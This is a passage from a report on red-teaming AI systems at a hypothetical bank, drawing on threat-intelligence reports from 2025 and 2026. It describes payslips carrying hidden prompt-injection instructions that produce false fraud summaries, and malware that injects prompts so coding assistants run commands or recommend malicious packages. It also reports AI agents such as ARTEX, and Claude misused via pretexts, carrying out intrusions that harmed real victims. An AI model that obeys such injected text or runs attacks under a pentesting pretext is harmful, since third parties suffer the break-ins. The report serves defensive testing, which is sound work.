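Programmers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* compares such faults to Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses with no general fix. The industry responds to Spectre by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding other layers of defence. The paper suggests treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate flaw within it.

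Testers might hide instructions in a payslip that produce a false summary, which the fraud analysts then accept. Blocking that wording would fix one flaw but not the whole class of flaws, since other wordings may work. The rules of engagement should state in advance what will count as a repair. For example, the bank might require fraud analysts to check the transfers as well as the summary before they label a payment, which would limit the damage from any wording.

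The Commission requires a root-cause analysis for each finding, which is difficult when nobody can explain why a model followed one sentence and not another. But the bank can usually explain the system around the model. In the payslip case, the root cause would be that an outsider's text reached the analysts as if the bank had written it.

The rules also need to specify who reports a flaw to the model's developer and how long everyone waits before telling others. Other developers' models may have the same flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

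#### Rented models

Prompts that attack the assistant's rented model may break the model provider's terms. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. A provider that mistakes the testers for criminals could suspend the bank's account, and the live assistant would stop working.

The ECB advises firms to ensure their contracts allow tests on suppliers' infrastructure. For a rented model, the bank should obtain written permission that names the dates, accounts and methods. The testers should use a separate account so that a suspension does not affect customers. They should stop at once if they see another customer's data.

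Asking for permission can also spoil the test, because the provider's security staff belong to the blue team. The Commission lets a supplier's employees join the control team, so one person at the provider can give permission without alerting the colleagues who watch for attacks. If the provider refuses, the testers can run the bank's software with an open model instead. They must then state in their report that they tested the bank's permissions and filters but not the model its customers use.

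#### Live customers

Regulators want tests on live systems because a copy lacks the real staff and alarms. However, the European Commission forbids testers from making uncontrolled changes to data or deliberately interrupting a critical function. This rule affects two of the bank's three scenarios.

For the false-labels scenario, the testers can enter marked labels in the live system and see whether another analyst notices. The control team removes the labels before each monthly retraining, and engineers train a copy of the fraud model with the labels left in. Twelve weeks include two or three retrainings, so the testers have some chance of seeing the damage build up.

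For the hacktivist scenario, the testers can send the full flood of requests to a copy of the assistant. On the live assistant, they raise the traffic in small steps at a quiet hour, with someone from the control team ready to stop them. The testers who try to provoke offensive answers also need protection. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends limiting their exposure to disturbing material and offering support afterwards.

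Clean-up takes longer than in an ordinary test. The Commission requires testers to remove backdoors and other malicious software. The bank's testers must also remove marked labels, documents left in a search index and any false notes an agent has saved.

### Playbooks and Microsoft's lessons

MITRE's first playbooks cover prompt injection against company chatbots and are scripts that other teams can run. Cunningham and Dotter write that the code uses Ansible, a tool that automatically runs a written list of steps, and lets the user choose which model to attack. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its platform for imitating attackers.

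Such playbooks would help the bank run the same attack on its current model and a possible replacement. But any fixed attack can make a filter look better than it is, so the bank should use playbooks for comparisons and also have people adapt the attack.

Microsoft's AI red team has an unusual amount of practical experience. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues draw eight lessons from more than 80 operations. Several of them apply to the bank:

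- Testers should begin with what the system can do and where people use it.
- Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.
- Red teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on known problems, whereas a red team looks for new problems in a particular product.
- Automation lets a team try more attacks, but people still have to decide what to test and judge unclear results.
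- No team can make a system completely secure, so the aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

In one case, the team tested a product that used generative AI to process videos. The team found that it ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, which let an attacker send requests to the company's internal systems. The model had nothing to do with the flaw, and a team that only typed prompts would have missed it.

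### Should AI and cyber red teams merge?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that testing for flaws like the one in FFmpeg and testing for prompt injection are part of the same job. It relies on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams. No cyber team in the 69 papers exploited an AI component, while all 99 AI papers described attacks on one. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the owner agree on goals and rules, and no scanning, no vulnerability analysis and no exploitation of ordinary software.

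These figures cover only published work, which may differ from actual practice. A researcher who tests a model in a laboratory has no client to agree rules with, and a company that tests a real product may keep the details secret. Microsoft's FFmpeg case shows that at least one AI red team exploits ordinary software. Still, the gap in the papers is so complete that it probably reflects a real division between the two groups.

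The paper gives two reasons for merging cyber and AI red teams. Cyber teams already have rules of engagement, attacker profiles, mature tools and procedures for disclosing flaws, and extending these would be quicker than inventing them again. AI teams know how models fail, which cyber teams will have to learn anyway as more software contains a model. Cyber red teaming expanded in the same way to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

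Opponents reply that AI is different in kind from other software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate programmes that reward people for finding them. They also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* answers that attackers don't care whether a weakness counts as AI or software and will take the easiest route. Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe together, so somebody has to test the whole system. This is a good argument for joint tests, and the bank's scenarios support it because the altered-settings attack needs someone who understands code repositories, while the payslip attack needs someone who understands models. But it doesn't settle where people should report flaws, because a joint team could send a model's flaws to a specialist AI centre and software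 flaws to an existing one.

Majumdar and colleagues would also add lawyers, policy experts and specialists in the product's field. For the bank, those specialists should include at least a fraud analyst.

### Four measurements

Suppose the bank's altered-settings exercise produced these invented results:

| Step | Result | Help given | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email ten developers | Sent on day 1 | None | None |
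| 2. Run the script on a developer's computer | Succeeded on day 2 | None | None |
| 3. Get the altered file into a repository | Reviewer rejected it on day 9 | Copy of the repository | Reviewer did not tell the security team |
| 4. Read the decoy key through Claude Code | Succeeded on day 11 | None beyond the copy | None |
| 5. Use the key from outside | Succeeded on day 12 | None | Alarm after 3 hours; key blocked after 30 |

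The testers reached their goal, because nobody blocked the payment key within 24 hours, but they needed help to do it. The report should include both facts. Saying only that the testers stole a payment key would exaggerate the danger, and saying only that the reviewer stopped the attack would hide the slow response at the end.

**Steps completed.** The testers completed two of the five steps without help. The bank learns more from this than from the final result, because it shows that code review worked and the rules for Claude Code did not. Steps differ in importance, though, so a team shouldn't average the number completed across scenarios. Majumdar and colleagues also warn against treating red teaming as a contest to capture as many flags as possible.

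The first alarm came ten days after the first script, and staff took another 27 hours to block the key. The bank should measure these two periods separately, since better alarms would shorten the first and clearer duties the second. It should also record that the reviewer did not report the file, because the investigation could have begun three days earlier if he had.

An average detection time can mislead when some attacks go undetected. If staff notice two attacks after two and four days but miss two others for all 84 days of testing, an average of three days leaves out the two worst results. The report should give all four results, with the last two as "more than 84 days".

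The bank can estimate the cost of the exercise from the testers' working days, the fees for the model and the hours staff spent on false leads. These figures help it decide whether to repeat the exercise, but they are a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because a criminal doesn't have to observe safety limits or write weekly reports, and can reuse the same email at a hundred banks.

Automation may reduce some of the cost. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that chooses, runs and scores attacks once a tester states the goal in ordinary language. They say it cuts weeks of work to hours, and report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model without human-written code. They work for Dreadnode, which makes the tool, so the bank might want an independent test. The saving applies to preparing and running attacks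 on a model, but the bank would still have to wait for a developer to open an email.

### What 50 failures prove

Suppose the testers upload 50 payslips with hidden instructions, and the assistant ignores all of them. The attack's true success rate could still be fairly high, so the bank could be wrong to conclude that the attack does not work.

As with repeated injection attempts, the chance that 50 independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)^50, where *p* is the success rate. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

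(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

At any success rate above 5.8%, 50 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this threshold, here 6%.

A fraudster who opens several accounts might make 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 5.8% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is about 5%, and the chance that 100 all fail is about 0.05², or 0.25%. The bank's clean result is therefore compatible with a chance of about 99.75% that the fraudster succeeds at least once.

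| Trials, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

To bring the last figure below 5%, the testers would need more than 5,800 failed attempts in a row. They could automate that many uploads to a copy of the assistant, but they couldn't send that many emails to 400 developers. For attacks on people, a whole exercise may be a single trial, so the report should describe what happened without giving a success rate.

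The 5.8% is an upper limit on the true rate, which may be zero. It applies only to attempts like those the testers made, and 50 uploads of one payslip provide very little evidence about other wordings or more skilled attackers.

Small samples can also make a repair look better than it is. Suppose three of 50 payslips work before the bank changes its filter and none of 50 work afterwards. If the change had no effect, the three successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 trials, and all three would land in the first 50 about 12% of the time. The bank should run more trials before announcing that the filter has solved the problem.

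### Evidence that intelligence-led tests find more

The ECB argues that penetration tests usually examine one system in isolation and therefore don't capture a full attack on a firm's people, processes and technology. The Commission repeats this argument in its regulation. Neither gives figures, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* also relies on reasoning, without comparing the results of teams with and without threat intelligence.

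The reasoning also combines two separate advantages, broader scope and threat intelligence. A red team may find more than a penetration tester because it attacks the whole firm, so even good evidence that red-team tests outperform penetration tests would not show that the intelligence made the difference.

Threat intelligence may not help testers find flaws in AI systems. Participants in the two public contests on attacking agents broke every model without imitating any known attacker, and a vulnerability scanner might have found Microsoft's outdated copy of FFmpeg. Intelligence may be more useful for deciding which flaws the bank should repair first when a team finds dozens of them.

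For a fair comparison, the organisers would give two teams at a bank the same system and the same number of days, but give only one team the targeted threat report. Judges who didn't know which team had the report would rate the findings. One team might simply be better, so the organisers would repeat the test at perhaps ten banks, assigning the report at random each time. Even then, if the report made no difference, the team that had it would come out ahead at eight or more of the ten banks about 5% of the time.

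Before the judges could compare results, the organisers would have to wait a year or two and check which weaknesses criminals had tried at similar banks. Counting findings would not be enough, because an intelligence-led team may report fewer flaws but more of those that attackers go on to use. The ECB is well placed to attempt this check because it runs a knowledge centre for TIBER-EU, to which national authorities can send anonymised findings from their tests.

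## Updating the exercise as attackers change tactics

The invented bank's test can last more than a year, and attackers may change their methods before it ends. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI agents to carry out break-ins, and attackers were using it by August. A profile the bank approved in June would not have included it.

### Five reports from Google

A team can notice such changes by comparing successive reports from the same investigators. Google Threat Intelligence Group published one on attackers and AI in November 2025 and four more over the following year. The last column lists only what Google explicitly said it had not seen, because a subject's absence from a report proves little.

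| Report | Seen against AI systems | Seen done with AI | Expressly not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | False pretexts that got hacking advice out of Gemini; malicious software with built-in prompts meant to mislead AI security tools | Russia's APT28 used software in Ukraine that asked a model for commands as it ran | A breakthrough in influence campaigns |
| February 2026 | Attempts to copy Gemini; theft of access keys from open-source AI tools | Research on victims, phishing, trials of agents | Direct attacks on frontier models or AI products by state-backed groups; agents at work in real attacks |
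| May 2026 | Malicious OpenClaw skills; the LiteLLM compromise | A previously unknown flaw, probably found with AI; agents probing a Japanese technology firm | A breakthrough against the core security of frontier models |
| September 2026 | Theft of AI research and models; tampering with coding assistants | A mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours | Fully autonomous attack pipelines |
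| November 2026 | Altered Claude Code settings; theft of access to models | exploit_agent; ARTEX and similar tools | None in Help Net Security's account |

The last column is the quickest to check against an old profile. For example, a bank that copied February's finding into its profile would have to update the profile once MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE altered Claude Code's settings.

Such findings can also change as others repeat them. Help Net Security quotes Google in September as having seen no fully autonomous pipelines used against real targets. SecurityBrief Asia limits this to pipelines for zero-day flaws, which the software's maker has not yet fixed. The set of agents that Google found on an open server, called exploit_agent, attacks flaws that already have a fix, so it overturns only the broader version of the September finding.

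Given the September report, the earlier ranking of attacks should also change its entry for prompt injection by criminals from "demonstrated" to "observed". IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German news article, describes DUSTMAKER, malware from TeamPCP that uses prompt injection to make coding assistants run commands in the background. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the group altered the descriptions of software packages so that assistants would recommend malicious ones to developers. Both articles, however, rely on Google's report.

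### New behaviour or new visibility

A new entry in a threat report may mean that attackers have changed tactics, or only that someone has noticed what they were already doing. UNC6508 was stealing research for almost three years before Google described it, so its appearance in the 2026 reports is weak evidence that attackers changed tactics that year.

The record on agents has a similar gap. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had no evidence of agents in real attacks, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had already described attackers who got Claude to carry out intrusions with minimal human oversight. Both companies may have been right about what they could observe, since neither can see how attackers use the other's model. A red team that read only Google's series would have dated attackers' adoption of agents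 several months too late.

A profile should give separate dates for an attacker's first known use of a method and for its publication. If the first use came before the previous report, the new entry at least partly reflects better visibility. ARTEX is an easier case because nobody could have downloaded it before July 2026.

### Four kinds of change

It helps to sort changes by target, route of access, speed and concealment, because each affects a different part of the exercise.

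A new **target** changes the goal in the profile and sometimes the list of organisations at risk. The attackers in Google's February findings mainly targeted Gemini's own capabilities. By September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, extortionists were stealing models, prompts and source code from healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies as well as technology firms. The bank's fraud model could interest the same people, so the bank should reconsider its low ranking of model theft.

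A new route of access changes where the attacker starts. DUSTMAKER takes access tokens from the memory of GitHub's automated build machines, which TeamPCP can then use to publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks. When the bank next rehearses a poisoned-package attack, its harmless test package should also pass those checks. Otherwise the exercise would test a defence that the real attacker can already bypass.

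**Concealment** has increased in some attacks and decreased in others. DUSTMAKER hides among the files that coding assistants keep in a project's folders, where developers expect frequent changes. UNC6508 runs its own models on victims' cloud accounts, out of AI developers' view. But tools such as ARTEX "trade stealth for velocity", as Google puts it in Help Net Security's article, and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The bank needs at least one quiet attack and one noisy one, because an alarm that catches the noisy attack may miss the quiet one.

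**Speed** has changed the most, and it affects the number of attempts, the deadlines and the skill that the team assumes.

### The record on automated attacks

#### The six-hour campaign

Between April and June 2026, Mandiant investigated an intruder, probably a criminal after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud account. The intruder gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instruction files. The resulting agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, stole thousands of passwords and keys, corrected their own errors and kept changing the internet address they attacked from. Their traffic came from the compromised organisation's legitimate addresses.

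The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out, not counting the original break-in. ITPro reports that the intruder had prepared the instruction files in advance. A red team that gives itself six hours should therefore start with cloud access and finished instructions.

In the same report, Google described an open server with a system called Recon, which managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. Recon shows that attackers can also automate the tedious task of checking which stolen keys still work.

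#### exploit_agent

In November, Google reported its first case of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop". The system, exploit_agent, used several commercial and local models to turn new security updates into attacks.

According to Help Net Security, the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The open server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for removing backdoors that rival attackers had left on hacked sites. A comment in the settings file called the project a "pilot". The stolen data on the server shows that the operator had real victims, but not how many the agents broke into on their own. An analyst can record the automated attacks as observed and should leave their success rate blank.

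#### ARTEX and the FBI alert

ARTEX turns a goal stated in ordinary language into commands for several agents. It has no model of its own and connects to models such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and had no visible restrictions when the attackers presented their work as penetration testing.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defensive advice on 30 October, two weeks before the FBI's alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* summarises the FBI's main points. Some intrusions went from the choice of target to privileged access in under three hours. With ARTEX, small groups with little expertise can run several campaigns at once. The tool is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as partner portals and old services.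 Its traffic is noisy, but defenders have little time to act on the alarms.

The alert covers several attackers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists these:

- Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, attacked customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service in October. It tried to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments, and the security company Huntress found at least 162 that it had compromised.
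- A Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved ARTEX.
- Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine.

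Some accounts confuse attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* refers to attempted sign-ins. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days, far more than the nine known compromises. By the lower figures, known successes were about 7% of the attempts on ConnectWise's customers and less than 5% of Vapor Panda's targets. The profile should describe an attacker who can keep operating despite frequent failures.

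### What faster attacks change in a test

Fifty failed prompt injections are weak evidence that the bank's assistant is secure, and even weaker against an attacker whose software can try thousands of versions overnight. The testers should run large numbers of attempts on a copy of the assistant and use the live system to find out when the bank notices and blocks the attempts.

**Parallel attacks.** Suppose agents attack ten of the bank's partner portals at once, and two security analysts each need 90 minutes to investigate and close one intrusion. After three hours they will have closed four, and the attackers might have privileged access through the other six. A test of one portal would have shown a response time of 90 minutes and missed this backlog. The bank may need to let its software cut off portals automatically, and the exercise should then record how often the software cuts off a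 legitimate partner.

ARTEX may let an attacker at the lowest level of RAND's scale run a campaign that used to take a team. This applies mainly to easy targets, since Help Net Security describes the tools as able to exploit simple vulnerabilities. Nothing in the ARTEX cases suggests that an amateur could now steal a closely guarded model.

The bank also needs a faster way to test its repairs, because exploit_agent starts work when an update comes out. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its mass exploitation had already fallen from weeks to days. The bank can release a harmless update for one of its own web applications and measure how long it takes to reach every copy.

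Testers who use attack agents should restrict them to an agreed list of addresses and keep a way to stop them immediately. Otherwise, an agent that follows links between companies could attack a partner who never agreed to the test.

The bank can keep most of the steps in its scenarios and change how quickly and how often the testers carry them out. Google writes that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gives stolen credentials and unpatched systems as examples. The FBI's advice is equally familiar: to list every internet-facing system, restrict administrators' interfaces, limit permissions and slow down bursts of requests.

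### Revising a state-backed profile

The table compares what an analyst could have written about state-backed groups in February and in November 2026. It describes a type of attacker and gives the group behind each entry, if known.

| Field | February 2026 | November 2026 | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Espionage; cryptocurrency for North Korea (observed) | The same, plus unpublished AI research (observed, UNC6508) | Visibility; the thefts began in 2023 |
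| Attacks on AI products | None seen | Altered Claude Code settings (observed, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE) | Probably new behaviour |
| Starting access | Phishing; false recruiters (observed, UNC2970) | The same, plus a supplier's customers (observed, Storm-0940) | New case of an old method |
| Tools | Commercial models; a trial of Hexstrike, an agent tool (observed, APT31) | ARTEX (observed, Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda); open models on victims' cloud accounts (observed, UNC6508) | New behaviour for ARTEX; unclear for the cloud accounts |
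| Time to privileged access | Empty | Under three hours (inferred from other ARTEX attacks) | New behaviour |
| Organisations attacked in one campaign | Empty | More than 200 (observed, Vapor Panda) | New behaviour, or better counting |
| Tolerance of being caught | Low (inferred) | Low for UNC6508; higher for users of ARTEX (inferred) | New behaviour |
| Staff and budget | Empty | Empty | None |

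The November column combines the abilities of at least four groups. A test that gave them all to one attacker would exaggerate the threat, so each scenario should either follow one group or be labeled as a combination of several.

The entry for supplier access shows why the last column is useful. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group already described the North Korean group UNC4899 as notable for attacks through suppliers. An analyst who compared only the February and November profiles would have mistaken this route for a new one.

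Suppose that the bank had three state-backed scenarios in February. It might revise them like this:

| Scenario | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A false recruiter deceives a developer | Keep, and continue into Claude Code's settings | State-backed groups still use the approach, and one has added the later step |
| A spy copies executives' mail for months | Keep | UNC6508 worked this way, and alarms tuned to ARTEX would probably miss it |
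| A spy persuades the public assistant to help with hacking | Drop | It gives no access to the bank, and attackers can run models of their own |
| An intruder at an IT supplier reaches the bank, and agents attack ten portals at once | Add | Storm-0940's attack on ConnectWise's customers; the FBI's warning about partner portals |
| A spy runs an AI model on the bank's cloud account | Add | UNC6508 |

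If there is time to add only one full scenario, the supplier scenario is the better choice because it tests the bank's contracts, alarms and staffing together. The cloud scenario can be a short check in which a tester starts a small model on an expensive machine in the bank's cloud account and records whether anyone notices before the bill arrives.

### When to revise

Full tests may be three years apart, while ARTEX went from release to an FBI alert in four months. Between full tests, the bank can set triggers that make somebody review the scenarios:

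- **A new ATLAS technique or case study.** After each monthly update, an analyst checks whether the bank has the component involved and whether an existing scenario already covers the behaviour. A technique that has only changed its name or number requires no new test.
- **An incident at a supplier.** Staff first search the bank's own records for signs of the same intruder. The red team then rehearses the route, starting with whatever access the supplier had. A bank that used LiteLLM would have had reason to do this in March 2026.
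- **A new tool or permission.** If the bank lets its public assistant change a customer's address, a planted instruction that once produced only a strange reply could redirect a new bank card. The attack text may be years old, but the consequence score is out of date.
- **A model change.** A new version may resist old attacks and fail against others, so the team repeats its injection tests before the switch. If the bank sells access to a model, it should also watch for copiers on release day, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model showed.

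The bank could add the release of a popular attack tool to the list. Anyone who had tested ARTEX on a copy of the bank's systems in August would have been about three months ahead of the FBI's alert. Most new tools never become important, however, so an hour's reading is usually enough.

Each trigger needs a named person and a deadline. Without them, a report can sit unread while everyone assumes a colleague has dealt with it.

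### Why old scenarios are rerun

Attackers keep using methods that work, and a fix can later be undone by accident. An update may restore a default setting, or a new employee may reopen a permission that somebody closed after the last exercise. The bank should therefore keep each dropped scenario with its scripts and repeat the technical part occasionally.

Repeating an unchanged scenario is also the only fair way to measure progress. In the altered-settings exercise, the first alarm came ten days after the first script ran. Suppose the bank next rehearses an ARTEX attack and gets an alarm within an hour. Its staff may have improved, or the new attack may be easier to detect. If the bank then repeats the old attack and gets an alarm within a day, its staff have probably improved.

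A fixed attack becomes easier to block over time, as the tests of prompt-injection defences showed. The team can first run the old attack unchanged and then let the testers adapt it. The report should give the two results separately, because the first run measures the bank's progress and the second measures how well it would withstand an attacker who has also learned.

### The limits of sharing

Each organisation sees only part of what attackers do, so all would benefit from sharing what they know, but several obstacles make this difficult.

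Investigators hold back details while a case is open or a flaw is unfixed. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals' plans to exploit a flaw in a "popular" administration program but did not name the program. Withholding the name protected the program's users, but a red team could not tell from the report whether its own company ran it. Investigators also mark reports to show who may receive them. The FBI marked its ARTEX alert TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. A stricter marking could stop the bank from sharing a report with the outside testers who need it.

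AI developers compete with each other, as banks do. No single developer could see all the work of the espionage group that switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex. To see all of it, the developers would have to share information with each other about their customers and the weaknesses in their products. A company that admits an attack may also lose business to a competitor that kept quiet about the same one. Anonymous schemes such as MITRE's only partly solve these problems.

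**Attackers read the same reports.** Google expects the publicity around TeamPCP and the open-source release of its malicious software to encourage imitators, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Attackers also learn from reports what to hide. For example, criminals can delete the long comments and invented severity scores that Google used to recognise AI-written code in May. A red team can allow for this by removing the published signs from its own test attack and checking whether the bank still detects it.

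Keeping an attack secret can also do harm. ARTEX's developer removed the original from GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition kept spreading, and researchers counted more than 1,600 exposed control panels by early November. Attackers already had the tool, so keeping quiet about it would mainly have left defenders uninformed. But when only the bank's testers know about an attack, the bank can tell other banks at once which defence failed and how to repair it, and withhold the working attack until the supplier has fixed the flaw.
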